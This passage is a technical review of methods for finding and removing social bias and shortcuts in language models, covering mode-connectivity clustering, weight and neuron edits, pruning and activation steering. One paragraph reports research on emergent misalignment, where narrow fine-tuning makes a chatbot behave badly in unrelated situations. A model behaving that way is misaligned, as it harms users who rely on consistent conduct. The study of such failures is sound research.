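Juneja and colleagues reply that HANS separates the clusters more cleanly, but it does so only slightly. The best HANS score in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average, compared with 1.0 for the best ordinary score. The constituent pairs are better evidence, because a cluster that was merely worse wouldn't do better on them. On QQP, however, ordinary scores separate the clusters much better than PAWS-QQP does, with a gap of 7.0 standard deviations compared with 2.4. Juneja and colleagues accept that word order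 may not explain how the QQP clusters differ. They also measured ordinary performance and convexity gaps on the same validation sets, which may exaggerate the link between the two.

In this experiment, a developer who kept the most accurate of many MNLI runs would probably have avoided the smaller cluster. Choosing the most accurate run is not a safe rule, though, since D'Amour and colleagues found almost no correlation between MNLI and HANS scores across 100 runs of BERT-large. A developer with a single run at 83.9% would also have no reason to be suspicious.

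The Euclidean distance between two models is easier to calculate than the convexity gap:

$$\lVert \theta_A - \theta_B \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{A,i} - \theta_{B,i})^2}$$

Juneja and colleagues found that the distance between models' weights, which can be measured without any texts, also produced strong clusters that predicted HANS accuracy. They consider it possible that distance, rather than the barrier, matters most for a model's strategy. But a given increase in the convexity gap went with a larger increase in distance within clusters than between them, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

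Later evidence suggests that distance is not a reliable substitute for the barrier. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied networks during training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, then trained both copies identically. For small image networks, the final distance between the copies correlated strongly with the barrier. For BERT models fine-tuned on QNLI, another inference test, the correlation was weak or absent.

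### Permutation symmetry

A barrier can also appear between two models that compute the same function. For example, a network could have one input $x$ and two neurons, each of which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The network adds the two results.

| Network | Weight into neuron 1 | Weight into neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | The absolute value of $x$ |
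| B | −1 | 1 | The absolute value of $x$ |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | Always 0 |

Suppose model B is model A with its neurons reordered. The reordering doesn't change the function the model computes, a property called permutation symmetry. A and B are therefore equally good, but averaging their weights gives a useless model, so the loss barrier between them is not evidence about how they work.

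Juneja and colleagues tried to rule this out with an algorithm that searches for the best match between the neurons of two models. For their BERTs, the best match it found was the original order. This makes sense because all the models started from the same pretrained weights, and fine-tuning is too brief to reorder the neurons much. The algorithm could have missed a better match, though.

Transformers have other symmetries. For example, a model computes attention scores by multiplying "query" vectors by "key" vectors, so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves the scores unchanged. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed for four classes of symmetry and found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity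 and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, adjusted both models at once, choosing transformations to minimize the loss along the line between them. The barriers almost disappeared for language models with 160 million weights and were small for models with billions.

These results make it harder to interpret a barrier between separately pretrained models. They don't explain the MNLI clusters, because two models that answer HANS questions differently can't be rearranged copies of each other. But if similar adjustments also removed the barrier between the two clusters, a barrier would be weaker evidence that two models use different strategies. This test would be worth running on the MNLI models.

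### How many models the method needs

This method needs several models to cluster, so it doesn't help an auditor who has downloaded one classifier and can't retrain it. Fine-tuning the 100 QQP models took about 500 GPU-hours, and measuring the loss along the lines between 100 models took another 114. A handful of runs could easily miss a basin as rare as the one that held 12 of the 100 MNLI models. Clustering also can't reveal a bias that all the runs share, and all 100 MNLI models failed on passive sentences.

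The result also depends on how the models are trained. RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT but was pretrained for longer. When Juneja and colleagues compared RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI, they found barriers of about the same size but no clear clusters, and much better HANS scores. BERT's clusters largely disappeared when the researchers trained just the added classification layer first and then the whole model, but its HANS scores shifted only slightly.

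### Mechanistic mode connectivity

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, proposed a general explanation for these barriers. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same kinds of change to the input leave their performance unaffected. For example, a model that identifies animals by their shape is dissimilar to one that relies on the background, because changing the background should affect only the second model's performance. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path exists between two models, even after allowing for symmetries, the models must be mechanistically dissimilar.

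They proved this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and tested it on larger image classifiers. In one test, they added a small box to each training photo, whose position gave away the correct label. They found curved low-loss paths between a model trained with these boxes and one trained without them, but no straight low-loss path, even after matching up the neurons.

Under the conjecture, a barrier between two models implies that they use different mechanisms, but models with different mechanisms may have no barrier between them. For example, every point between two perfect solutions of a purely linear model is also a perfect solution, whichever features each uses. An auditor who finds that all models lie in one basin therefore can't conclude that they have the same biases. If the conjecture is right, the barriers between RoBERTa models mean that those models also differ in some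 way that HANS accuracy doesn't capture.

Lubana and colleagues used the idea to remove a shortcut. They trained models on photos, 60% of which contained a box that revealed the label, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 photos without boxes. Ordinary fine-tuning with a small learning rate gave 75.8% accuracy on clean photos, but when the researchers kept the box and swapped the photo behind it, the model still gave the box's label 90.1% of the time. Their method instead trains the model to reach weights separated from the original weights by a loss barrier, and to represent photos with and without boxes alike. With this method, the model gave the box's label only 8.8% of the time, about chance level for ten labels, and accuracy on clean photos was 74.1%. To use the method, a developer has to know the shortcut well enough to collect examples without it.

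### Work from 2025 and 2026

More pretraining doesn't always lower the loss barriers between fine-tuned models, although the RoBERTa result might suggest that it does. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On QNLI and on RTE, a smaller inference test, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. They did not examine which shortcuts the models used.

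Two studies of generative models are compatible with the idea that models that behave similarly share a basin. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes training each of 18 models twice, with different seeds, to follow simple rules. At the worst point on the line between the two versions, the model typically kept 98% of the gain from training. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) examined models specialised for different tasks with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Barriers grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35. Neither result shows whether models that use different shortcuts for the same task would be separated by a barrier.

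Fine-tuning a chatbot on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, a problem known as emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for models that fit the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. Such models may still exist, since the search varied only the learning schedule and covered one fine-tuning task.

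How far a model's weights move during fine-tuning may also indicate how well it generalizes. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They fine-tuned each model to compare angles between cities on questions that stayed within the Americas or within the rest of the world, then tested it on questions that mixed the two. The pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Models whose weights changed less during fine-tuning tended to do better, with a correlation of −0.40 between weight change and accuracy.

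That correlation accounts for only about 16% of the variation, and the distance is probably a symptom of a poor internal representation. A poor model seems to move further because it has to rebuild that representation to fit the new task. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal representations, the poor models' accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%.

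### Social bias

No published study appears to have grouped language models by the loss barriers between them and found that the groups differ in social bias. There is good evidence that social bias varies with the seed. For instance, *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports a correlation of only about 0.60 between different pretraining runs' gender-bias scores for the same professions. But bias could vary smoothly within a single basin.

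*You Only Debias Once* (2025), whose tests include census income data, reports the closest result on fairness. It tried averaging the weights of two separately trained models to offer a choice of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and the error rate was high at the midpoint. Error usually rises between the weights of separately trained networks anyway, so the rise here isn't evidence that the two models differed in bias.

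Separately pretrained BERTs have the same problem. A researcher would first have to align their symmetries, and choosing the alignment that minimises the loss barrier might remove the evidence the researcher is looking for.

Classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model would be a better start. Baldini and colleagues' toxicity classifiers are a natural candidate because the seed strongly affected the largest model's difference in error rates between posts that do and don't mention religion. A researcher could fine-tune several dozen such models, cluster them by convexity gap on ordinary posts and then compare the clusters' error rates on new posts about religion. The test could easily find nothing, because a bias that affects only a few posts may not raise the average loss between two models.

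## Locating bias in particular weights

An auditor with white-box access to a single model can look for the weights behind a bias. Most methods start from a bias measure, estimate how much each weight or group of weights affects it, and change those with the largest effect. If the bias falls and the model keeps its other abilities, the auditor has found weights that affect the bias. Because these methods need a measure, someone has to name the bias first.

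### How GRADIEND edits weights

Training uses gradients to change a model's weights. A gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) uses gradients to learn a change to the weights that makes a model treat two groups, such as men and women, more alike.

For gender, they start with sentences in which a name determines a masked pronoun, such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could". They calculate one gradient with "she" as the correct answer and another with "he". Much of each gradient is unrelated to gender, such as the part that makes the model more likely to predict any pronoun. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels the part they share, as in this invented example with three weights.

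| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for "she" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient for "he" | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first weight affects the choice between the two pronouns.

Let $W$ be the model's $n$ weights, $\nabla_+ W$ the gradient for the answer that fits the name and $\nabla_- W$ the gradient for the opposite answer. The difference is $\nabla_\pm W = \nabla_+ W - \nabla_- W$. Drechsel and Herbold train a small network to predict this difference from $\nabla_+ W$ alone, and everything has to pass through a single number $h$:

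$$h = \tanh(W_e^\top \nabla_+ W + b_e)$$

$$\text{dec}(h) = h\,W_d + b_d \approx \nabla_\pm W$$

The tanh function keeps $h$ between −1 and 1. The differences for "she" sentences and "he" sentences point in roughly opposite directions, so the network predicts them best if $h$ is close to 1 for one pronoun and −1 for the other. $W_e$, $W_d$ and $b_d$ each have one entry for each of the $n$ model weights, and $b_e$ is a single number, so the network has to learn $3n + 1$ numbers. For BERT-base, that is over 300 million. The method leaves out the layer that predicts masked words, so that an edit has to change the rest of the model.

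On new sentences, the correlation between $h$ and the correct pronoun was 95.7 for BERT-base, where 100 is perfect. It dropped to 71.3 when the researchers added sentences whose masked word has nothing to do with gender, for which $h$ should be 0. The method therefore separates the two pronouns well but often assigns a gender to neutral words. Similar detectors for race and religion showed how the models group people. The one trained on Black and white people often worked more like a detector that distinguishes white from non-white people.

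As with a probe that separates "he" from "she", a high correlation is not evidence of a stereotype, because the gradient in the formula already depends on which pronoun is correct.

To edit the model, Drechsel and Herbold add a multiple of the decoder's output to its weights:

$$\widetilde{W} = W + \alpha\,\text{dec}(h)$$

A gradient points towards higher loss. Adding the difference for a "she" sentence therefore makes "she" less likely and "he" more likely, and reversing the sign of $h$ or $\alpha$ does roughly the opposite. Reversing both signs gives almost the same edit as reversing neither, because

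$$\alpha(h\,W_d + b_d) - (-\alpha)(-h\,W_d + b_d) = 2\alpha\, b_d$$

Pairing each of 15 values of $h$ with each of 16 values of $\alpha$ produced 240 edited models. The selected model best combined balanced probabilities for the two genders with good performance on ordinary text. Even with $h = 0$, when the edit consists only of $\alpha b_d$, it moved BERT-base towards balance.

An edit like this can change every weight a little, so it identifies a direction in parameter space more than particular weights. The largest entries in $W_d$ mark the weights that change most, but an auditor would have to change only those weights to find out whether the bias depends mainly on them.

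### Results of the edits

The table shows the effect of the gender edit on BERT-base, with 95% margins of error.

| Measure | Ideal score | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet stereotype score | 50 | 61.24 (±1.89) | 60.49 (±1.93) |
| SEAT | 0 | 0.61 (±0.29) | 0.51 (±0.19) |
| GLUE | 100 | 78.09 (±1.59) | 78.37 (±1.55) |

All three changes are well within the margins of error, so the edit did not clearly help or harm this model. It helped BERT-large more, lowering its stereotype score from 61.3 to 55.7, but barely changed that model's SEAT score.

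Drechsel and Herbold also ranked many debiasing methods on StereoSet and SEAT, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and averaged the ranks over seven models. The original models scored 0.17. Drechsel and Herbold's edit scored 0.46, the best result for a single method that changes weights. Iterative nullspace projection, which removes gender from the representation, scored 0.67, and the two methods together scored 0.88.

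These ranks, based on StereoSet and SEAT, are weak evidence that a model is fairer, because the researchers also used GRADIEND to make deliberately biased models. The versions biased towards women scored 0.36 and those biased towards men 0.32, so both ranked as less biased than the originals.

Editing for race and religion worked less well. The edit based on Asian and white people improved the average StereoSet rank but lowered the GLUE score by 2.8 points. No method, including the older ones, significantly improved SEAT scores for race or religion. Drechsel and Herbold partly blame their training data, which didn't distinguish "Christian" as a religion from "Christian" as a name, or "black" as a race term from "black" as a colour.

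A developer who wants a classifier also has to decide whether to edit the model before or after fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on a small pronoun test and then edited it, its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 36.5%. Most of the other fine-tuned models scored 63.46% both with and without an edit. This suggests that they gave all 104 test items the same label, so we can learn little from the experiment about how editing affects a working classifier.

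### Biased attention heads

Other methods score whole components of a model. In each BERT layer, 12 attention heads separately calculate how much each token's vector should draw on the others. BERT-base has 12 layers and therefore 144 heads. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, multiplied the output of head $j$ in layer $i$ by a number $m_{i,j}$, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 if the head is switched off. A head's bias score is then

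$$b_{i,j} = \frac{\partial\, |\text{SEAT}|}{\partial\, m_{i,j}}$$

If a head's score is 0.2, turning the head down from 1 to 0.9 should lower the model's SEAT score by about 0.02. A negative score means that turning the head down would increase the bias. The calculation needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model, so it takes little compute even for large models.

For gender, 45 of BERT-base's heads had positive scores. The next table shows what happened when Yang and colleagues switched heads off. Pseudo-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts masked words, so lower is better.

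| Heads switched off | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| The 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| The 3 with the lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Switching off the top three heads lowered the SEAT score more than switching off three at random. It did little damage on other tasks, with accuracy rising from 83.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, for example, and falling from 69.1% to 67.5% on RTE. But about 90% of the measured bias remained, and switching off the other 42 heads made the model much worse at predicting words without reducing the bias further. The score used to rank the heads describes the effect of a small change to one head, so it doesn't predict well what happens when many are switched off at once.

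Yang and colleagues had used the SEAT score to choose the heads, so they checked the result with LPBS, which uses BERT's word probabilities. Switching off the top 30 heads lowered the LPBS score for all three associations they tested. With all 45 off, the score for gender and science fell from 0.97 to 0.62, but the score for gender and career rose from 1.39 to 1.57.

Attention patterns support the idea that the scores pick out heads involved in stereotypes. In one head, the attention between "emotional" and "women" was 0.0167, and replacing "women" with "men" lowered it to 0.0073. Across 500 sentences from a misogynistic Reddit forum, heads with positive scores gave significantly more attention to the stereotyped pairing than to the swapped one, while the other heads did not.

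Yang and colleagues applied the same scoring to GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and to four BERT models that earlier researchers had debiased. The debiased models had fewer biased heads but still had some. In three of the four, some heads that originally reduced the bias now increased it.

The original BERT-base has a SEAT score of 1.35 here and 0.61 in Drechsel and Herbold's study, because the two studies use different word lists and texts. SEAT depends so much on such choices that comparing the size of the reductions makes little sense.

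### Bias neurons

After the attention heads, each transformer layer has a block that expands every token's vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the vector again. Each number in the expanded vector, after the nonlinear function, is the activation of one of the block's neurons. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) searched for neurons that make a model prefer stereotyped answers in English, Chinese, German and Filipino.

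They turned CrowS-Pairs sentences into questions with a gap, such as "___ are always too sensitive about things". The bias on a question is the probability of the stereotyped answer ("women") minus that of the alternative ("men"). They then reduce one neuron's activation $w$ to 0, raise it back to its normal value in $m$ steps and add up the gradients along the way:

$$IG^2(w) = \frac{w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial\left[P\left(d_1 \mid \tfrac{k}{m}w\right) - P\left(d_2 \mid \tfrac{k}{m}w\right)\right]}{\partial w}$$

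Here $d_1$ is the stereotyped answer and $d_2$ the alternative. With enough steps, the neuron's score approximates the total change in the gap as the neuron goes from off to fully on. If the gap is 0.10 with the neuron off and 0.30 with it on, the score is about 0.20. The attention-head score measures only the slope at the normal setting, so it could miss an effect that appears only when a head is nearly off.

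Gamboa and colleagues set the highest-scoring neurons to 0 and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about two people from different groups. In the questions they used, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". If $a$ is the share of questions a model gets right and $f$ the share of its other answers that match the stereotype, the bias score is

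$$s = (1 - a)(2f - 1)$$

A model that answers "unknown" 40% of the time and picks the stereotype in 75% of its other answers scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Change | Loss of accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.07 | −85% | 10.29 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | −22% | 4.41 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.29 | −26% | 1.51 points |

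The Llama result is the hardest to interpret, although it looks the most impressive. A model that guesses at random gets a bias score of 0, because half of its wrong answers match the stereotype. The edit cut Llama's accuracy on general tests from 53.5% to 43.2%, so part of the fall in bias may just reflect damage to the model. Olmo's result is easier to interpret, since the model lost about a quarter of its bias but little accuracy. Choosing neurons instead by how selectively they respond to biased sentences reduced bias by only 1% to 20%.

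In Llama, most of the bias neurons were in the last two of 32 layers. The neurons also differed between languages. English and Chinese shared 30.6% of their top 500 neurons, and Chinese and Filipino shared 12%. An auditor who uses English texts to find and remove bias neurons may therefore leave much of the bias in other languages.

### Fairness pruning

A simpler way to score a neuron is to measure how much its activation changes when a prompt mentions a different group. In *Fairness Pruning* (2026), Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López used pairs of prompts such as "The Christian/Muslim was applying for the job. The interviewer thought". For a set $P$ of pairs, the score of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ is

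$$\text{BiasScore}_{i,l} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \left|\, \mu\big(a^{(1)}_{i,l,p}\big) - \mu\big(a^{(2)}_{i,l,p}\big) \right|$$

where $\mu(a^{(1)})$ and $\mu(a^{(2)})$ are the neuron's average activations over the tokens of the two prompts.

The average score was highest in the last layer of all three small generative models tested, two from the Llama 3.2 family and the Spanish-English Salamandra-2B. This may not mean much, because the score uses raw differences and so favours layers whose activations are large anyway.

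Martra and colleagues then removed the top neurons by setting their weights to 0. These are the BBQ results for religion in the two Llama models, with bias scores in percent.

| Model | Neurons removed | Bias when the text lacks the answer | Bias when the text has the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
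| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the smaller model, removing five neurons lowered one bias score and raised the other, and removing 40 raised both. In the larger model, removing 20 neurons turned one of the scores negative, meaning the model was now biased against the stereotype. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

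Martra and colleagues attribute the pattern to the absolute value in their formula, which hides whether a neuron pushes the model towards or away from the stereotype. If one neuron adds 3 points of bias and another removes 4, both can have high scores, and deleting both raises the bias by 1 point. The effect on generated text was just as unpredictable. Removing the same five neurons made a police officer in one story search a Black man instead of threatening to shoot him, but made the neighbours in another story start to hate a Latino family.

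The neuron with the highest score for religion scored 32% higher than the next one, but removing it alone changed very little. Martra and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate. The neuron may also just detect which religion the text mentions and have little to do with stereotypes.

The smaller model kept an average of 99.49% of its scores on five general tests across four edits that each removed 5 or 20 neurons. The abstract presents this figure alongside edits of up to 40 neurons, but these tests did not cover the 40-neuron edit. They also did not cover the 20-neuron religion edit of the larger model, which had the largest effect in the table.

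A score that tracks direction seems to work better. According to Martra and colleagues, Voria and colleagues used integrated gradients to find neurons in BERT models that push towards a specific stereotyped answer. They found one to three per stereotype, and removing these neurons consistently made BERT less confident in that answer.

### Effect and storage

If editing certain weights reduces a bias, those weights can affect the bias but may not be where it was stored. Suppose early weights raise the score for "she" by 2 points whenever a sentence mentions a nurse. Changing a later weight to lower the score by 2 points in those sentences would remove the effect from the output but leave its source intact. A probe could still find the association, and later fine-tuning might bring the effect back.

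An auditor can also miss weights that carry a bias. Suppose two neurons respond equally strongly to exclamation marks, and the next layer uses whichever signal is stronger. Switching off either neuron alone changes nothing, so integrated gradients give both a score of 0, although switching off both would remove the shortcut.

Comparing an edit with random edits of the same size, as Yang and colleagues did, helps show that the choice of weights matters. To argue that a bias is mainly in those weights, an auditor would also need evidence that edits elsewhere can't remove it equally well. This evidence is much harder to get because there are so many possible edits.

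### Subnetworks that avoid a shortcut

Researchers can look for a large part of the network that works without the bias, instead of looking for a few biased weights. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024) did this for image classifiers in *Debiasing surgeon*. They kept every trained weight fixed and learned only which ones to delete.

Their method attaches a probe that tries to predict the shortcut feature, such as a background colour, from the network's representation. It then chooses the deletions that minimise

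$$J = \mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}) + \gamma\, I(b, \hat{b})$$

The first term is the loss on the real task. The second is the mutual information between the true colour $b$ and the probe's prediction $\hat{b}$, which is 0 if the prediction contains no information about the colour. A higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to removing the colour relative to accuracy.

In one test, nearly every handwritten digit in the training set had a background colour that matched its label. The table gives accuracy on digits with random background colours.

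| Training digits with the matching colour | Full network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.5% | 97.8% |
| 99.5% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| 99.7% | 46.0% | 89.4% |
| 99.9% | 10.0% | 22.3% |

The subnetworks had lost between 36% and 47% of their weights. With 99% matching colours, the probe's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 15.7%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. On celebrity photos, where hair colour correlates with gender, accuracy at recognising blond hair rose from 80.4% to 87.1%.

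Choosing which of many thousands of weights to delete is itself a kind of training, and Nahon and colleagues used data without the colour shortcut to do it, so their result doesn't establish that the unbiased solution was already in the network. They also cite earlier work that found subnetworks avoiding a shortcut in untrained networks. In their own experiments, however, deletion alone wasn't enough. The network learned only the colours at first, and picked up other features gradually after the first pass through the training data. After ten passes, the subnetwork scored 46.4% and the full network 16.7%, compared with 97.8% and 88.5% after full training. The network evidently has to learn something about the shapes of the digits before deletion can isolate it. This would also explain the failure at 99.9%, where almost no training examples contradict the shortcut.

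Removing a shortcut can also lower average accuracy. In a test where each digit had two background colours that both predicted its label, removal raised accuracy on digits that contradicted both colours from 7.7% to 35.9%, but lowered the average over all four groups from 58.9% to 36.4%.

A follow-up, *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for unbiased data by giving more weight to examples in the original training set that contradict the shortcut. With ten classes and a shortcut that holds 99% of the time, each counterexample counts about 890 times as much as an ordinary example. De Moura Matos and colleagues report that the resulting subnetworks are competitive with leading debiasing methods and can beat them after fine-tuning. Both methods need a label for the shortcut feature of every training image, so neither can discover an unknown shortcut.

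### Random changes to the weights

An auditor can also change all the weights at random and see which changes affect the bias. Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, did this with ten small networks that make predictions from tabular data about people. The networks had the same design but different random seeds.

For each network, the researchers made 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, they multiplied every weight by its own random number, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They then measured the bias of each copy as the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, and fitted a linear model:

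$$\text{bias} \approx c + \sum_j \beta_j q_j$$

where $q_j$ is the number that multiplied weight $j$. A large $\beta_j$, positive or negative, means that the bias is sensitive to that weight. The linear models explained about 86% of the variation in bias, and a small fraction of the weights accounted for most of the effect.

To compare the ten networks, Savani and colleagues scaled each network's list of coefficients to length 1 and stacked the lists into a matrix. The matrix would have one singular value of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ and nine of 0 if the lists were identical, and ten of 1 if they were unrelated. The values were all close to 1, so knowing which weights matter in one network doesn't help to find the ones that matter in another.

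The differences between the lists are weak evidence that the networks work differently. The networks started from different random weights, so even those that work in the same way could have their neurons in a different order, which would make their lists look unrelated. Each network also has more than 9,000 weights, and 1,000 altered copies are too few to estimate that many coefficients precisely. The resulting errors would make the lists look less alike.

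BERT classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model would allow a fairer comparison, since their neurons mostly stay in the same order. Until someone compares the important weights across several such runs, it is safer to assume that a map of biased heads or neurons applies only to the checkpoint it came from.

Randomly changing a network's weights can also reduce bias. Savani and colleagues kept the altered copy with the highest accuracy among those whose bias was below 0.05. This worked well on the small networks, but gradient-based methods did better on a larger image classifier.

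### Reading bias from the weights alone

The methods above all run data through the model. Serna and colleagues (2021) instead trained a classifier that takes another network's weights as input and predicts whether that network is biased. To get enough examples, they trained tens of thousands of image networks with known biases. For networks that recognise coloured digits, the classifier distinguished strong from weak bias with more than 99% accuracy. For networks that recognise gender from faces, it was about 90% accurate at identifying which of three ethnic groups the network was biased towards.

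Such a classifier could screen published models without test data, but only for the biases in its training examples, and probably only for models of the same design. Producing those examples would also take a lot of compute for transformers. Juneja and colleagues needed about 500 GPU-hours to fine-tune 100 BERTs, so fine-tuning 10,000 would take about 50,000 GPU-hours.

Their clustering of MNLI models by the distances between weights alone is a result of this kind for BERT. But an auditor can't tell from the distances which cluster relies more on word overlap, and would still have to run HANS on at least a few models from each.

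## Intervening in models whose outputs look fair

A model can make the same decisions for two groups and still represent them differently. A probe can detect the difference, but to find out whether that difference can affect a decision, researchers have to change the model's activations and check whether the output changes. In one recent experiment, a model approved Black-named and White-named mortgage applicants at the same rate, but changing its activations turned nearly all of its approvals of White-named applicants into denials. Researchers disagree about whether such results reveal a hidden bias or only show how a model behaves in a state it would never reach on its own.

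### Causal mediation analysis

An early version of this approach borrows from the study of medical treatments. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this analysis to gender bias, with a neuron or an attention head in place of the aspirin.

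They took texts $u$ such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of the next word:

$$y(u) = \frac{P(\text{he} \mid u)}{P(\text{she} \mid u)}$$

In their example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y$ is 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ rises to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find out how much of it passes through one component, the researchers combine the two texts:

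| Effect | Word in the text | Component's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Total | man | as for "man" |
| Direct | man | as for "nurse" |
| Indirect | nurse | as for "man" |

In the last row, the text still contains "nurse", but one component has the activation it would have for "man". If "he" becomes more likely, that component carries part of the effect.

In a small GPT-2 model, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all the neurons. But the effects of changing each neuron separately added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 for changing them all together. A search that scores neurons one at a time can therefore miss most of an effect.

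The results for BERT were less clear. When Vig and colleagues scored multi-word continuations with one method, a few attention heads in BERT-large seemed to account for most of the effect, but with another method they didn't.

The total effect also mixes stereotypes with ordinary grammar. If a model had no stereotype about nurses, $y$ would be 1 for "nurse". If $y$ for "man" stayed at 13.1, the total effect would still be 12.1, because "he" is the usual pronoun for a man. A component with a large indirect effect may therefore carry only the meaning of "man".

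### Mortgage decisions in Gemma-3

Newer studies often intervene on a whole layer. Researchers run pairs of texts through the model, calculate the average difference between their activations at that layer, add the difference to the activations for a text and count how many decisions change. For $N$ pairs of applications with Black-associated and White-associated names,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,B} - h_{i,W}\right), \qquad \tilde{h} = h \pm \alpha\mu$$

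where $h_{i,B}$ and $h_{i,W}$ are the activations for the two versions of application $i$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering. With $\alpha = 1$, steering moves the activations as far as changing the name does on average.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B, an open generative model from Google, on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan, loan-to-value ratio and county, and differed only in the name. The model had to answer with one letter for "approve" or another for "deny".

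The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the White-named applicant and 10 in favour of the Black-named one. The model's approval rate rose with credit score, so its decisions weren't random.

The length of the average difference $\mu$ grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race, then suppresses it before answering. But the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of its growth between those layers reflects the growth of the activations in general.

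The steering test used 100 pairs. The model approved 32 of the White-named applications and 31 of the Black-named ones. For the 32 approved White-named applications, adding $\mu$ in layers 18 to 24, with $\alpha = 40$, changed almost all of the approvals to denials. Steering in early or late layers had little effect.

To check whether the large difference in late layers was just noise, the researchers took $\mu$ from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, where the model is sensitive to steering. With $\alpha = 10$, this reversed all 32 approvals, so the late layers do contain information that can affect the decision. This doesn't show that the information is more potent there, because the vector from layer 46 is much longer and the same $\alpha$ gives a harder push.

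### An asymmetry that differs between models

Steering had much less effect in the other combinations that Tripathy and Buckmann tried. Steering approved applications with Black names towards White names rarely produced denials, and steering denied applications in either direction rarely produced approvals. They interpret this as a directional bias that tests of outputs can't detect.

If moving an application towards Black names simply lowers its chance of approval, then moving an approved Black-named application towards White names should make its approval more secure, and moving a denied White-named application towards Black names should leave it denied. These results need no special explanation. But moving denied Black-named applications towards White names seldom got them approved, and this asymmetry does need explaining. One possible reason is that the denied applications were further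 from the threshold than the approved ones, so a move of the same size wasn't enough. The published tests don't rule this out.

Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese open model, also had equal approval rates and a growing internal difference, but its asymmetry was the opposite of Gemma's. Steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names and in later layers.

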